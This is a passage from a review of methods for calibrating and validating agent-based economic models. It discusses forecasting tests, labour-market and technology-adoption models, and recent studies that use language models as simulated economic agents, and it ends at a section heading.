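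A surrogate can also supply training data for a neural estimator. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, trained one network on 1,000 runs of the Brock–Hommes market and used it to generate 9,000 more examples for a second network, which estimated the posterior. In both versions of the market, this gave a lower average error than using 10,000 real runs. It also cut computing time from 65 to 10 minutes in one version and from 68 to 16 in the other. For a labour market model that takes a minute per run, 9,000 fewer runs would save 150 hours on one processor.

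The generated examples do not account for all the savings, because the two procedures also learned their summaries differently. When Zhang and colleagues held everything else fixed, adding the generated examples improved nine of ten fits in one version but worsened eight of ten in the other. They fitted the model to only one artificial dataset per version, so it is unclear how far the savings carry over to other models.

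### Differentiable simulators

All the methods so far treat the simulator as a black box. The slopes that automatic differentiation provides for sensitivity analysis can also guide calibration, because a search can follow them towards parameters that fit the data better, as in training a neural network. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* describes how to rewrite three well-known models for this purpose, including Sugarscape and Axtell's model of firms.

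Agents' discrete choices make it hard to calculate how a model's results change with its parameters. Suppose a worker finds a job if a random number is below the job-finding rate of 0.38, and the number is 0.50. Raising the rate to 0.381 changes nothing, and the same is true for almost every other number, so the calculated slope is zero. But across many workers, a rate that is 0.001 higher means one more hire per 1,000 job seekers, so the true slope is 1. The usual remedy is to replace the sudden switch with a smooth curve when calculating slopes. A steeper curve makes the slopes less biased but much more variable between runs.

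The rewritten models needed less computation to calibrate with slopes than without them. However, the slopes can be unreliable when a model's behaviour is far from what equations for averages would predict, and such cases are the main reason to use an agent-based model. *Large Population Models* (2025) reports this problem in a simulation of Covid-19 in New York City, where people decided whether to isolate or to install a contact-tracing app. The slopes for these yes-or-no decisions varied so much that calibration became unstable and needed excessive sampling. Models of technology adoption may have the same problem, because a firm's decision to adopt is also a yes-or-no choice.

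### Models with many parameters

Even with neural methods, modellers of large economies estimate only a few parameters. Wiese and colleagues applied their model, which covers firms, banks, households and housing, to 38 countries. They estimated only the seven parameters that seemed to improve its forecasts most. Three of these turn a behaviour on or off, so they tried all eight combinations and estimated the other four parameters for each one with a million samples. They fitted the model to the average growth rates of output, inflation, household consumption, government consumption and investment between 1990 and 2013.

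Five averages provide little evidence for estimating four parameters. For Austria, the parameter for how far a firm's capital limits its production target has a posterior mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with 0.29 under a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The data narrowed the range considerably but left it wide, and reporting a single "calibrated value" would hide that uncertainty.

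More computing power won't solve this problem, because the data contain too little information. Suppose each of the 464 occupations in the occupational mobility model had its own probability that a job changer stays in it. Eleven years of monthly unemployment and vacancy rates amount to 264 numbers, many of them almost the same as the one before. No method could estimate 464 separate probabilities from them, but survey records of individual job changes could supply many of the probabilities directly. So it makes sense to set as many parameters as possible from data on individuals and to use the aggregate series only for the few that remain.

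Before fitting parameters to real data, a modeller can repeat Platt's test on their own model by choosing parameter values, simulating artificial data and trying to recover the values. If a parameter cannot be recovered from data the model itself generated, real data of the same kind will not be enough to estimate it either. The modeller then needs to add another moment that depends on that parameter, or should show the results for several values across its plausible range.

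## Testing the model against evidence it was not fitted to

Calibration makes a model match data its author chose, so that match is little evidence for the model. Tests against other evidence fall into five kinds, each harder to pass than the one before. They check whether the inputs are realistic, whether the simulated individuals behave plausibly, whether the model reproduces stylised facts, whether it predicts hold-out data (data kept out of calibration), and whether it predicts the effect of an intervention. *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* (Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues, 2021) reports that many agent-based models aim only at stylised facts and that their validation often stays rudimentary. Which tests a model has to pass depends on its purpose. Schelling's board doesn't have to forecast anything because it illustrates a mechanism, but a model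 used to advise a government on retraining has to forecast.

### Inputs and individual behaviour

A model with realistic inputs starts from a population that resembles the real one in how characteristics combine, as well as in each total. Suppose half of a town's 1,000 workers are over 50 and half work in manufacturing. If the program draws age and industry independently, about 250 workers will be over 50 and work in manufacturing. The real number could be anything from 0 to 500, so a shock to manufacturing could affect a very different group of workers in the model than in the town.

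Data sources also disagree. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, describe a US consumption survey that left out the rent homeowners implicitly pay themselves, which the national accounts count as consumption. They add that modellers often write more code to prepare the starting population than to run the model. This preparation makes the simulation's starting state realistic, but it doesn't show whether the model's rules change that state realistically over time.

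Modellers can check the rules of small models in laboratory experiments. For larger models, *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) explains that they usually borrow rules from management research or from studies of individual firms and households. Where records of individual decisions exist, a modeller can fit the rule to some people and test it on others. Sun and Müller did this for Chinese farmers deciding whether to join a programme that paid them to turn cropland back into forest. They tested the rule's predictions on households and plots they had held back, but did not test the simulation as a whole.

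That omission matters because interaction can magnify small errors in how a model represents individual behaviour. In Granovetter's crowd model, a difference in thresholds that a survey could hardly detect determined whether adoption stalled or reached everyone.

### Why a few stylised facts prove little

According to Fagiolo and colleagues, journals expect an economic agent-based model to reproduce at least the general shape of some aggregate patterns. Other rules would often produce the same patterns, so a match doesn't show that the model's rules are correct. This problem, called equifinality, arises because adding up thousands of decisions hides most of what distinguishes one mechanism from another.

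Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve whether firms imitate each other or ignore each other and wait for the price to fall. Herrmann and colleagues fitted two models to the spread of four items on Twitter. In one, a user's chance of hearing the news depended on their contacts, as in the Bass model. In the other, each informed contact had a separate chance of passing it on. The two models behaved alike on the data used to fit them.

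Francesco Lamperti tested how well common summary statistics distinguish between similar models. He took 12 versions of a random walk with a drift, used each in turn to generate the "real" data, and checked which of the 12 looked most similar to it. Choosing the version with the closest variance identified the right one in 2 of 12 cases, and choosing the closest mean did so in 7. Random guessing would be right once on average. Lamperti's own measure, which compares how often short sequences of rises and falls occur, identified the right version in 11 cases.

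Means and variances do poorly partly because they ignore order. Shuffling the months in a series of unemployment rates leaves both unchanged. But Platt's comparison showed that sequences don't capture differences in level.

Guerini and Moneta (2016), in *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*, estimate which variables drive which others in the simulated series, do the same for the real series, and compare the two causal structures. For a model meant to guide policy, this is a more demanding test than comparing the shapes of the series, since two models can produce the same path of unemployment even if vacancies drive it in one and wages drive it in the other. However, the estimate of the real economy's causal structure rests on statistical assumptions that may be wrong.

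### Several patterns at several scales

Ecologists face the same problem with simulated forests and animal populations, and they address it with pattern-oriented modelling, which Volker Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005. The modeller collects several patterns observed at different scales, such as individuals, groups and the whole population, and uses all of them to choose between versions of the model. A pattern can be weak evidence on its own, provided that the versions produce different results for some of the others.

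For example, the machine from the section on adoption saves firms $10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000, and gets cheaper every year. Its spread could be explained by firms buying it once it pays for itself within three years, imitating the industry as a whole, or learning only from their own trading partners. The table shows the point when half of the firms have adopted, assuming that trading partners do not resemble each other in how much they would save.

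| Pattern | Falling price | Imitating the industry | Learning from partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total adoption over time | S-shaped | S-shaped | S-shaped |
| Average saving of adopters | $13,200 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Adopters among the partners of adopters | About half | About half | Clearly more than half |

The aggregate curve is consistent with all three explanations. Data on individual firms' savings can distinguish the price explanation from the other two, and data on the links between firms can distinguish those two from each other. If the price explanation is right, adopters save about $6,400 a year more than non-adopters. If it is wrong, the expected difference is zero. A survey of 50 adopters and 50 non-adopters would be large enough to tell which is true, because it would estimate the difference with a standard error of about $800.

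Each further pattern helps only if it is independent of the others. If one candidate model in five can match any given pattern, a single pattern leaves 200 of 1,000 candidates, and three independent patterns leave 8. A modeller should list the patterns before running the model, because anyone who looks for matches afterwards will find some.

Even so, several candidates may survive. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) reports a referee's suggestion that validation has succeeded for a given policy question if every surviving model gives the same answer to it. Suppose only the price and imitation models of the machine survive. Both predict the same number of firms owning one in three years if prices keep falling as before, so a modeller can answer that question without knowing which model is right. But they give different answers on whether free machines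 for a few pioneers would speed up adoption, so validation has failed for that question.

### Three orders of work

Windrum and colleagues compare three approaches to empirical validation, which differ mainly in when the data enter.

In indirect calibration, the modeller picks stylised facts, builds a model with behaviour as realistic as the evidence allows, and checks whether the model reproduces the facts. The modeller then restricts the parameters to values that keep the match. This approach, used in the Keynes+Schumpeter models, works for industries and whole economies, needs no detailed data on individual parameters, and encourages modellers to explain many facts with one mechanism. Its weakness is equifinality, meaning that a wide range of parameter values may reproduce the same facts, and nothing ties those values to measured ones. Because the facts have already been used to restrict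 the parameters, they cannot later provide an independent test of the model.

Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner first use existing data and historical knowledge to set initial conditions and a plausible range for each parameter, with wide ranges where the evidence is poor. The modeller then runs many versions within these ranges, discards those whose output conflicts with the data, and looks for what the remaining versions have in common. Suppose 60 of 1,000 versions remain, and a training subsidy lowers unemployment in 58 of them. It is then fairly safe to conclude that the subsidy lowers unemployment, even though nobody knows which version is right. However, the method requires good data, and if an early estimate is wrong, the range may exclude the true value from the start. It also takes a lot of computing.

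History-friendly modelling also starts with calibration, but to a single industry. Franco Malerba, Richard Nelson and colleagues introduced it in 1999 with a model of the computer industry. The modeller writes the rules from case studies, company histories and anecdotes, checks that the model can reproduce the industry's history, and then changes a condition to see how the industry might have developed differently. Rosanna Garcia and colleagues used this approach to study how New Zealand winemakers took up a new kind of bottle closure.

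This approach uses qualitative evidence more fully than any other, and an industry expert can recognise and criticise the result. But an industry has only one history, so there is no second case to test the model on, and a modeller who knows the outcome can easily write rules that produce it. The history may also be disputed, as Windrum and colleagues note about the debate over whether inferior technologies win standards battles.

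The Werker–Brenner order seems the best default for a model of how a technology changes work across an economy, because surveys and employment records can narrow the plausible values of many parameters before the first run. Indirect calibration is a reasonable fallback where such data are missing.

### Data the model has not seen

Among the 43 models of innovation diffusion that Zhang and Vorobeychik reviewed, they found four recurring faults:

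- Modellers tune parameters to total adoption alone. Many combinations fit equally well, and because the models are so non-linear, overfitting is a danger even with few parameters.
- Few test the model rigorously on data that played no part in calibration.
- Few test both the individuals and the total.
- Few test predictions of the future, meaning data from after the calibration period.

Several of the farming models show the second and third faults. Berger compared simulated with actual land use in Chile, but he had calibrated the model on the same data, and he could check individual farms only in the starting year. In the Thai litchi model, total land use looked reasonable but the results for individual farms did not. Such a model might give a fair estimate of how much land changes use but a poor one of which farmers lose income. A labour market model could likewise get total unemployment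 right but be wrong about who is unemployed.

When modellers have data on individual decisions, Zhang and Vorobeychik recommend cross-validation. The modeller divides the individuals into, say, five groups, fits the model to four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test group. This shows whether the model holds for other people in the same years, but not whether it will hold next year, because everyone in the data faced the same prices and news. Zhang and Vorobeychik therefore also recommend forward validation, which splits the data by date. Chica and Rand, for example, fitted a model of purchases in a phone app to the first 60 days of data and tested it on the last 30.

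Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues modelled the adoption of rooftop solar panels in San Diego county. They used individual records from the earlier part of their data to estimate each household's probability of buying panels, then simulated the later part. They also rebuilt a solar model by Palmer and colleagues and tuned it to total adoption over the same early period. That model overfitted and forecast later adoption less accurately than their own. This is good evidence against tuning to totals, though it comes from one county and from researchers comparing a rival's model with their own.

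Passing a hold-out test is weak evidence for a model if rival models would have passed it too. For example, the two logistic curves with ceilings of 40% and 90% are still only 1.6 percentage points apart in the third period. If a modeller had fitted both curves to the first two periods and tested them against a survey of 1,000 firms in the third, both would probably have passed.

A hold-out set also becomes a less reliable test the more it is reused. If a modeller tries 20 versions that are no better than a benchmark and tests each independently at the 5% level, the probability that at least one appears significantly better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Anyone who revises a model after seeing the test results needs new data for the next test.

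### Forecasting the Austrian economy

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known forecasting test of an agent-based model. The model represents Austria at full scale, with about 8.9 million simulated people and firms in more than 60 industries. Tax rates, spending shares and production needs come from official statistics. Agents predict growth and inflation with a simple rule that they re-estimate as new data arrive.

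The team ran the model 500 times from each of 39 quarters between early 2010 and late 2019, up to three years ahead, and used the average of the runs as the forecast. They compared its errors with those of four standard models. An autoregression predicts each series from its own last value. A vector autoregression uses the last values of several series together, and an error-correction model adds the long-run relations between them. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the type that central banks use, derives the economy's path from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the GDP forecasts, in per cent. Some figures are calculated from the percentage differences the team reports.

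| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| Error-correction model | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

The agent-based model's three-year error is 49% lower than the vector autoregression's, but a simple autoregression does as well. The error-correction model has the smallest errors at all three horizons. For GDP, none of the differences between the agent-based model, the DSGE model and the simple autoregression is statistically significant.

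Poledna and colleagues claim only that the model can compete, which is fair. But the test could not have detected even a fairly large difference in accuracy at long horizons, because the decade contains little more than three separate three-year periods. The team also used the final, revised statistics. Austria's input–output tables appear four to five years late, so a forecaster at the time would have known less. The standard of comparison is also low, because according to *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026), DSGE models have been no more accurate than simple benchmarks at horizons beyond one quarter.

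When the team gave the model the actual path of exports, imports and government spending, its three-year error for GDP fell from 2.97 to about 1.26, so more than half of the error had come from outside the model. Scenario studies of AI also depend on outside inputs, since they take the technology's progress as given. The results by industry were less encouraging. Forecasts for construction were somewhat better than those of the vector autoregression, but the three-year error for real estate was almost four times as large as the autoregression's. Accurate forecasts of total GDP can therefore hide large errors in individual industries, and those errors matter when modelling displaced workers.

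### Forecasting 38 economies

Wiese and colleagues rebuilt the Austrian model, ran it for all 38 OECD countries, and compared it with their own larger model, in which they had calibrated seven parameters. They ran both models from each of 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017 and forecast three years ahead. The table shows how much smaller the models' errors were than those of an autoregression, so a negative figure means the model forecast worse than the autoregression.

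| Forecast | Rebuilt Austrian model, 1 quarter | 3 years | Calibrated model, 1 quarter | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −3% | −10% | 41% | 62% |
| Household consumption | −12% | −22% | 60% | 44% |
| Investment | 30% | 31% | 62% | 58% |

The calibrated model also had lower errors than the rebuilt one in 33 of the 38 countries. Another comparison used Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the observed data are under one model than under the other. About 65% of them favoured the calibrated model.

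These are by far the strongest published forecasts from a model of this kind, and testing 38 countries reduces the risk that the result is down to luck with one. But part of the gain may come from how Wiese and colleagues measured errors. Poledna and colleagues averaged 500 runs and calculated the error of the average. Wiese and colleagues calculated the error of each of 1,000 runs and took the median, which also counts random variation between runs as error. Suppose two models' average forecasts both miss by 0.5 points, but single runs scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one model and 1.0 in the other. The typical error of a single run is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 in the first model and √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12 in the second, so the first looks 37% better even though the average forecasts are equally good.

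Wiese and colleagues chose the seven parameters for their effect on forecasts. If they judged that effect on years after the calibration period, the test data had already influenced the model. The 38 countries also shared the same world economy, so they provide fewer than 38 independent trials. The 62% advantage could shrink considerably and still be large. Repeating the test with averaged forecasts, on years that played no part in building the model, would show how large it is.

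Good forecasts of this kind don't show that the model has the right mechanism. An autoregression can forecast GDP without representing firms, but it gives no basis for choosing between a wage subsidy and a tax on robots.

### Predicting the effect of a change

To test a model's mechanism, the modeller has to predict what happens when something changes. For example, the price and imitation models of the machine's adoption give the same forecast as long as the price keeps falling. But if the supplier stops cutting the price when 31% of firms have bought the machine, adoption stops in the price model and continues in the imitation model. Data from such an event would do more to distinguish the models than many years of data in which the price kept falling.

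A modeller can test a model on past events, such as a reform, by calibrating it to the years before, imposing the reform, and comparing the prediction with what happened. Predicting before the outcome is known is a better test. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe an example from a model they co-authored with Pichler and others. In 2020 the team entered the UK government's lockdown restrictions for each industry into a model of the links between industries. They forecast the second-quarter fall in output before any official figure was available, and their forecast was more accurate than those of most public and private forecasters.

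The forecast tested how the model spreads a shock from one industry to the next, but not how well the model predicts the shock itself, because the restrictions were an input. It also covered only one event, and a model that predicts the effects of a lockdown well may fail on a payroll tax cut, which works through hiring decisions.

Most policy experiments in the literature are weaker than this. A model of the Washington housing market by Geanakoplos and colleagues reproduced the boom and bust of 1997 to 2009 under the policies in force at the time. In simulations of other policies, stricter limits on mortgages restrained the bubble far more than higher interest rates did. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona argue that reproducing the real episode first makes such a comparison more credible than one in an imaginary economy. But nobody observed the outcomes of the other policies, so the experiment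 applies the model rather than testing it.

### The economists' objections

Economists have long complained that a modeller who drops the assumption of rational choice can choose any rule, because people can fall short of rationality in countless ways. Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality" in 1980. Defenders of such models reply that data and experiments can narrow the choice of rules, and that optimising models also contain free choices, hidden in the functions that agents maximise. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona note that DSGE modellers sometimes choose between two standard descriptions of people's preferences for practical reasons rather than realism.

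They also propose dropping any rule that does not improve a model's forecasts. Wiese and colleagues' calibration does this with three optional rules, which let firms forecast their own growth and adjust prices to their own demand and costs. It switched all three off in every country. The objection still applies to many published models, whose rules have no evidence behind them, but it no longer applies to the method. Forecasting cannot settle every choice of rule, though, because a rule that makes no difference to GDP may determine which workers lose their jobs.

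Critics also object that a model with so many parameters can fit anything. Poledna and colleagues take their parameters from statistics, regulations and accounting identities, or estimate them separately from time series, so that none can be adjusted to improve the forecasts. Others use hold-out tests, since an overfitted model should forecast badly on data it was not fitted to. Both are good answers, and the objection applies mainly to models that have never faced such a test. But counting parameters understates a modeller's freedom, because someone who tries ten hiring rules and keeps the best has in effect fitted another parameter, even if the final rule contains no adjustable number.

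Lucas's critique, that people may drop a rule of thumb when policy changes, is harder to answer. Suppose a new machine costs $36,000, and a simulated firm buys it if it would pay for itself within three years. Savings vary as before, so 309 of 1,000 firms would buy at once. The government then announces a $6,000 rebate that will start in three months. The simulated firms ignore the announcement, so those 309 still buy at the full price. When the rebate starts, another 191 buy, which costs the government $1.1 million.

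Real managers would weigh the rebate against the savings they lose by waiting for it. A firm that saves $14,000 a year loses $3,500 by waiting three months and gains the $6,000 rebate. Only a firm that saves more than $24,000 a year does better by buying now, and practically none does. So all 500 buyers wait, and the rebate costs $3 million. Adoption ends up the same in both cases, but each additional buyer costs the government $15,700 instead of $6,000.

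Agents in an equilibrium model would wait without the modeller having to specify it, an advantage that Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona acknowledge. An agent-based modeller must think of waiting and add it to the rule. Agents that learn partly solve this problem. In the model by Poledna and colleagues, agents update their forecasts of growth and inflation every quarter, so they adapt to a new policy once its effects appear in the data, but they would not respond to an announcement.

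Equilibrium models avoid the problem only by assuming that people understand the policy, calculate correctly and keep the same preferences. Many small firms would never hear of the rebate, so the true figure would lie between $1.1 million and $3 million. The critique therefore does not show that equilibrium models predict policy effects better. It does mean that a good forecasting record under one policy is little evidence of accuracy under another, and that a modeller should list the ways people could react to a policy and try the obvious ones. Evidence from earlier subsidies on how many buyers waited would be better than either assumption.

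### Rebuilding and documenting a model

Models can also fail because of programming errors. Rebuilding a model inside another, known as model-to-model comparison or docking, exposes such errors. Axtell and colleagues did this in 1996 by reproducing Robert Axelrod's model of cultural influence within Sugarscape. They distinguished three degrees of agreement between two programs: identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions, and only the same relations, such as more unemployment when firing is cheaper. For models that use random draws, statistically indistinguishable distributions are usually the right target.

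The comparison is most useful when the model does poorly. The Austrian model matched an autoregression in Poledna and colleagues' tests, but the version that Wiese and colleagues rebuilt with Sebastian Poledna's help did worse than one. The model may suit Austria better than other countries, the measure of error may penalise its noisier runs, or something may have changed in the rebuilding. Running the rebuilt version for Austria from the original 39 quarters, with averaged forecasts, would show which explanation is right. Wiese and colleagues designed their software so that users can swap one team's rules for another's, which makes such checks much easier.

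Others can rebuild a model only from a complete description. The usual standard for writing one is the ODD protocol (overview, design concepts and details), which Grimm and colleagues published for ecology in 2006. The overview covers the model's purpose, the agents and their variables, and the order of events in a step. The design concepts cover, for example, what agents can observe, how they interact and where chance enters. The details include the starting conditions, the input data and every rule in full.

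The order of events is the easiest item to leave out. Take again the market in which 2% of jobs end each month and 38% of job seekers find work. If people who lose their jobs start searching in the following month, unemployment settles at the usual s / (s + f), or 5%. If they can search in the same month, some find work before anyone counts them, and the formula becomes

u = s(1 − f) / (f + s(1 − f))

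which gives 3.2%. Both programs match the sentence "2% of jobs end and 38% of job seekers are hired each month". A reader who gets 3.2% instead of the published 5% can find the cause in minutes if the article lists the order of events, and may otherwise search the code for weeks.

Documentation has improved faster than testing. Zhang and Vorobeychik found that nearly all the diffusion studies in their review described the model adequately, analysed its sensitivity to parameters, and gave access to the code. A complete description lets other researchers run the tests that the original team left out.

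## Using language models as the simulated workers and firms

Writing the agents' rules is the hardest part of building most of these models, because modellers seldom have evidence for every choice a worker or firm might face. Since 2023, some researchers have used a large language model to make the choices instead. The program describes an agent's situation in a paragraph of text, the language model returns a decision, and the program turns it into an action.

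A language model replaces only the agents' decision rule, while ordinary code still matches workers with vacancies, records payments, updates prices and adds up the totals. In the occupational mobility model, for example, a prompt describing a dispatcher's age, savings and local vacancies could replace the formula for where people apply, but an occupation with 50 vacancies could still hire no more than 50 people. Language models are attractive because they are more flexible than fixed rules. A simulated firm with a written payback rule ignores a rebate that will start in three months, whereas a language-model agent might wait for it without being programmed to. Researchers would need to test whether it waits as often as real managers do.

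### EconAgent

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first macroeconomic simulations to use a language model for its agents. It covers 100 households over 20 years in monthly steps. It uses a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed.

Each month, the prompt gives a household's name, age, city, job, expected wage and savings, last month's spending and tax, the price of goods, the interest rate and the date. The language model returns the household's willingness to work and the share of its savings and income to spend, each as a number between 0 and 1. The prompt also contains the previous month's exchange, and every quarter the program prompts the language model to reflect on how the economy has changed.

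The rest of the economy runs on equations. Every working household produces 168 units of goods a month, one per hour. If households want 1,000 units and only 800 are in stock, the shortfall is 20% of demand, and the program raises wages by up to 1% and prices by up to 2%. The model also has a tax schedule and a rule for the interest rate.

Unemployment mostly stayed between 2% and 12%, and inflation stayed between −5% and 5% after the third year, while simulations with written rules produced swings of more than 20%. Wage growth was low in years of high unemployment (the Phillips curve, correlation −0.62), and output fell when unemployment rose (Okun's law, correlation −0.92).

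Reproducing Okun's law is weak evidence here because the model's accounting almost guarantees it. The model has no firms, so a household is unemployed when it chooses not to work, and output is 168 times the number of households that work. If unemployment rises from 5% to 6%, output falls by 1/95, or about 1.1%, whatever the households' reasons. The Phillips curve is better evidence, since the written rules gave it the wrong sign. But Li and colleagues took those rules from more complex models, where they had worked better.

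### Wage inequality in China

In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 Chinese workers over five years. Each worker has a routine, manual, cognitive or managerial occupation, and low, medium or high exposure to AI. Average pay starts at about 78,000 yuan a year in routine and manual jobs, 148,000 in cognitive jobs and 203,000 in managerial ones.

Once a year, a language model reads a short description of each worker and replies with one word. Employed workers can upgrade their skills, migrate to another occupation, resist (stay put) or exit. Unemployed workers can seek a job or remain without one. Fixed rules then determine the consequences:

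- A successful upgrade multiplies the wage by 1.21, and a failed one costs 5% of a year's pay.
- A highly exposed worker who stays put takes a 25% pay cut.
- 3% of workers are laid off each year, and 57% of those who seek a job find one.

The average wage of the top tenth of earners was 5.27 times that of the bottom tenth at the start and 7.66 times after five years. The fixed rules could produce much of this increase by themselves. If everyone in the top tenth upgraded successfully and everyone in the bottom tenth took the pay cut, the ratio would reach 5.27 × 1.21 / 0.75, or about 8.5, in one year.

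A more realistic estimate treats upgrading as a lottery. About 930 people had jobs at any time, and over five years they made 3,289 attempts to upgrade, of which 1,673 succeeded. In an average year, 36% of employed workers therefore got the 21% rise and 35% failed. If wages started out lognormally distributed and the program drew these outcomes at random, ignoring occupation and exposure to AI, the ratio would rise to between 6.1 and 6.4, depending on whether the cost of failure is temporary or lasting. Random draws would thus produce a third to a half of the reported increase without AI or any decisions. The actual rules probably widen the gap further, because success depends on a learning capacity that never changes, so the same workers tend to succeed again.

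Hu and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times with and without AI shocks, and with actions chosen either by the language model or at random from those available. The table shows the ratio after five years.

| Decisions made by | With AI shocks | Without AI shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.31 | 6.40 |
| Random choice | 5.68 | 5.77 |

More than half of the increase in inequality under the language model happened without any AI shock. When agents made random decisions, AI made no detectable difference. So AI's effect on inequality in this model depends on how the agents respond to it, and the prompt steers their response. The prompt for highly exposed workers includes "Your job is being rapidly replaced by AI" and a statement that they feel anxious every day. The article also gives these workers a fixed 54% probability of moving or leaving, so it is unclear how much of their behaviour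 the language model determines.

A modeller could isolate the effect of the fixed rules by setting the upgrade multiplier to 1 and the pay cut to zero while keeping the language model's decisions. Hu and colleagues report results only for the first change, and the ratio still ended above 5.27. Random choice is also a weak benchmark, because it makes about a quarter of employed workers quit each year. A better benchmark would draw each type of worker's action at random, with the frequencies that the language model produced for that type. If the ratio still reached 7.3, the language model would have contributed only those frequencies, which a survey could supply.

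The model also has no labour demand. Managerial employment grew from 97 to 139 because workers chose to become managers, without any employer seeking more of them, and the newcomers did not lower managers' pay. The study can therefore illustrate how workers' responses might widen wage gaps, but it cannot predict what AI will do to wages in China. Hu and colleagues say that their results are not validated forecasts.

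### Firms that decide whether to adopt

In *Can LLMs Simulate Economic Agents?*, Qi, Guo and Qi (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to play 30 manufacturing firms deciding whether to buy an automated visual inspection system. Over five rounds representing 2020 to 2028, the hardware cost fell from $8,000 to $500, inspectors' wages rose and the system became more accurate. Adoption rose from 0% in the first round to 10%, 20%, 43% and 50% in the next four.

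This looks like a diffusion curve, but every condition improved in every round, so a simple payback rule would also have produced rising adoption. Qi and colleagues did not test such a rule for comparison. The firms also did not influence each other. The prompt included the share of competitors that had adopted, but the researchers had fixed that share in advance, at 5% in the first round and 55% in the last.

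The description of the manager affected adoption far more than the economics did. Half of the firms adopted with a cautious "practical manager", all of them with a "rational optimizer" and none with a "risk-averse owner". Qi and colleagues interpret these as types of behaviour that span the range of real firms. But a modeller who can choose the mix of types can produce any adoption rate, so the mix replaces the threshold as the unknown parameter. For example, 60% adoption could mean 60% optimizers and 40% risk-averse owners, or 20% optimizers and 80% practical managers.

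Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated a larger market where 300 firms could buy AI services and, in half of the runs, insurance against the losses AI might cause. Adoption after 300 days was 84.4% with insurance and 75.0% without. The gap was 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 percentage points for the three seeds, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 19 points.

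The researchers built part of this effect into the simulation. The language model scores each firm's readiness to adopt, and the firm adopts only if its score clears a threshold set by the researchers' formula. Over time, the formula lowers the threshold by about 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the firms do. This helps produce the S-shaped curve that Yuan and colleagues count as evidence of realism. Without insurance, the formula also discounts adoption by neighbouring firms by a fifth, so a 50% adoption rate among neighbours counts as 40%. With insurance, the discount shrinks as more neighbours insure themselves.

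### AI agents that compete for jobs

A language model doesn't have to resemble a person if the simulated workers are AI systems. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar built AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform. Unlike Fofanah's AI applicants, which follow written rules, its agents choose their own prices and can train instead of bidding.

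The platform has 16 jobs per round, and each agent can take up to three. A fixed formula ranks the bids:

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

An agent that bids 55% of the client's budget instead of 90% raises its score by 22%. It would need a 39% higher reputation to get the same increase without cutting its price.

Over 100 rounds, seven of the eight language models won more work than either of two simple written strategies. The most successful, GPT-OSS-120B, took 15% of the market with winning bids averaging 55% of the budget. When the platform revealed earlier winning prices, agents undercut each other, and winning bids fell from 71% to 61% of the budget. Paying for quality instead of a flat fee roughly doubled clients' benefit, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the platform's scale. Both results held in every variant of the rules the team tried, but the effects on training were less consistent.

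Before using language models, Chiu and colleagues ran the market with agents that acted at random, and a Beveridge curve already appeared. The curve therefore came from the matching rules and is not evidence that language-model agents make realistic decisions. AI-Work contains no human workers, so it can't show whether AI displaces them, but it is a reasonable test of how a platform's rules affect competition between AI systems.

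### What researchers have checked

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed how researchers validate simulations that use language models as agents. They drew on earlier literature surveys and a database search in March 2025, and kept 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact and are meant to represent people. They excluded systems built to complete tasks, and simulated survey answers in which agents never affect each other.

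Fifteen of the 35 studies relied only on subjective validation, such as asking whether the agents seemed believable. Some studies had more than one main test: 12 used the judgement of people or of another language model, 14 used a loose comparison with well-known social patterns, and 12 used a comparison with data from real people. None carried out the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary, and most reported a single run. More recent work has used more runs. Hu and colleagues, for example, ran their comparison 30 times.

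Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. Modellers can read and remove a written rule, but nobody can fully explain why a network with billions of parameters gave a particular answer. Answers vary between runs, and a prompt that describes a member of a social group often produces a stereotype. Each run also costs far more, which discourages modellers from doing the many runs that testing requires.

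They also object that researchers often test the wrong thing. A study of how a social network's algorithm spreads opinions may check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, even though its conclusions depend on who responds to whom. In a labour market model, an unemployed agent could give a realistic account of its job search and still apply for far more jobs than real people do.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that a model can be trusted if it is carefully calibrated or simple enough to explain a mechanism, as Schelling's is, and that it is unclear whether language-model simulations can meet either condition. They see more promise in using them to study language itself, such as how stories and shared ideas shape behaviour. Their argument is a strong case against using language-model agents by default, but it applies less to simulations like AI-Work, in which the language model represents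 itself.

### Sensitivity to wording and model version

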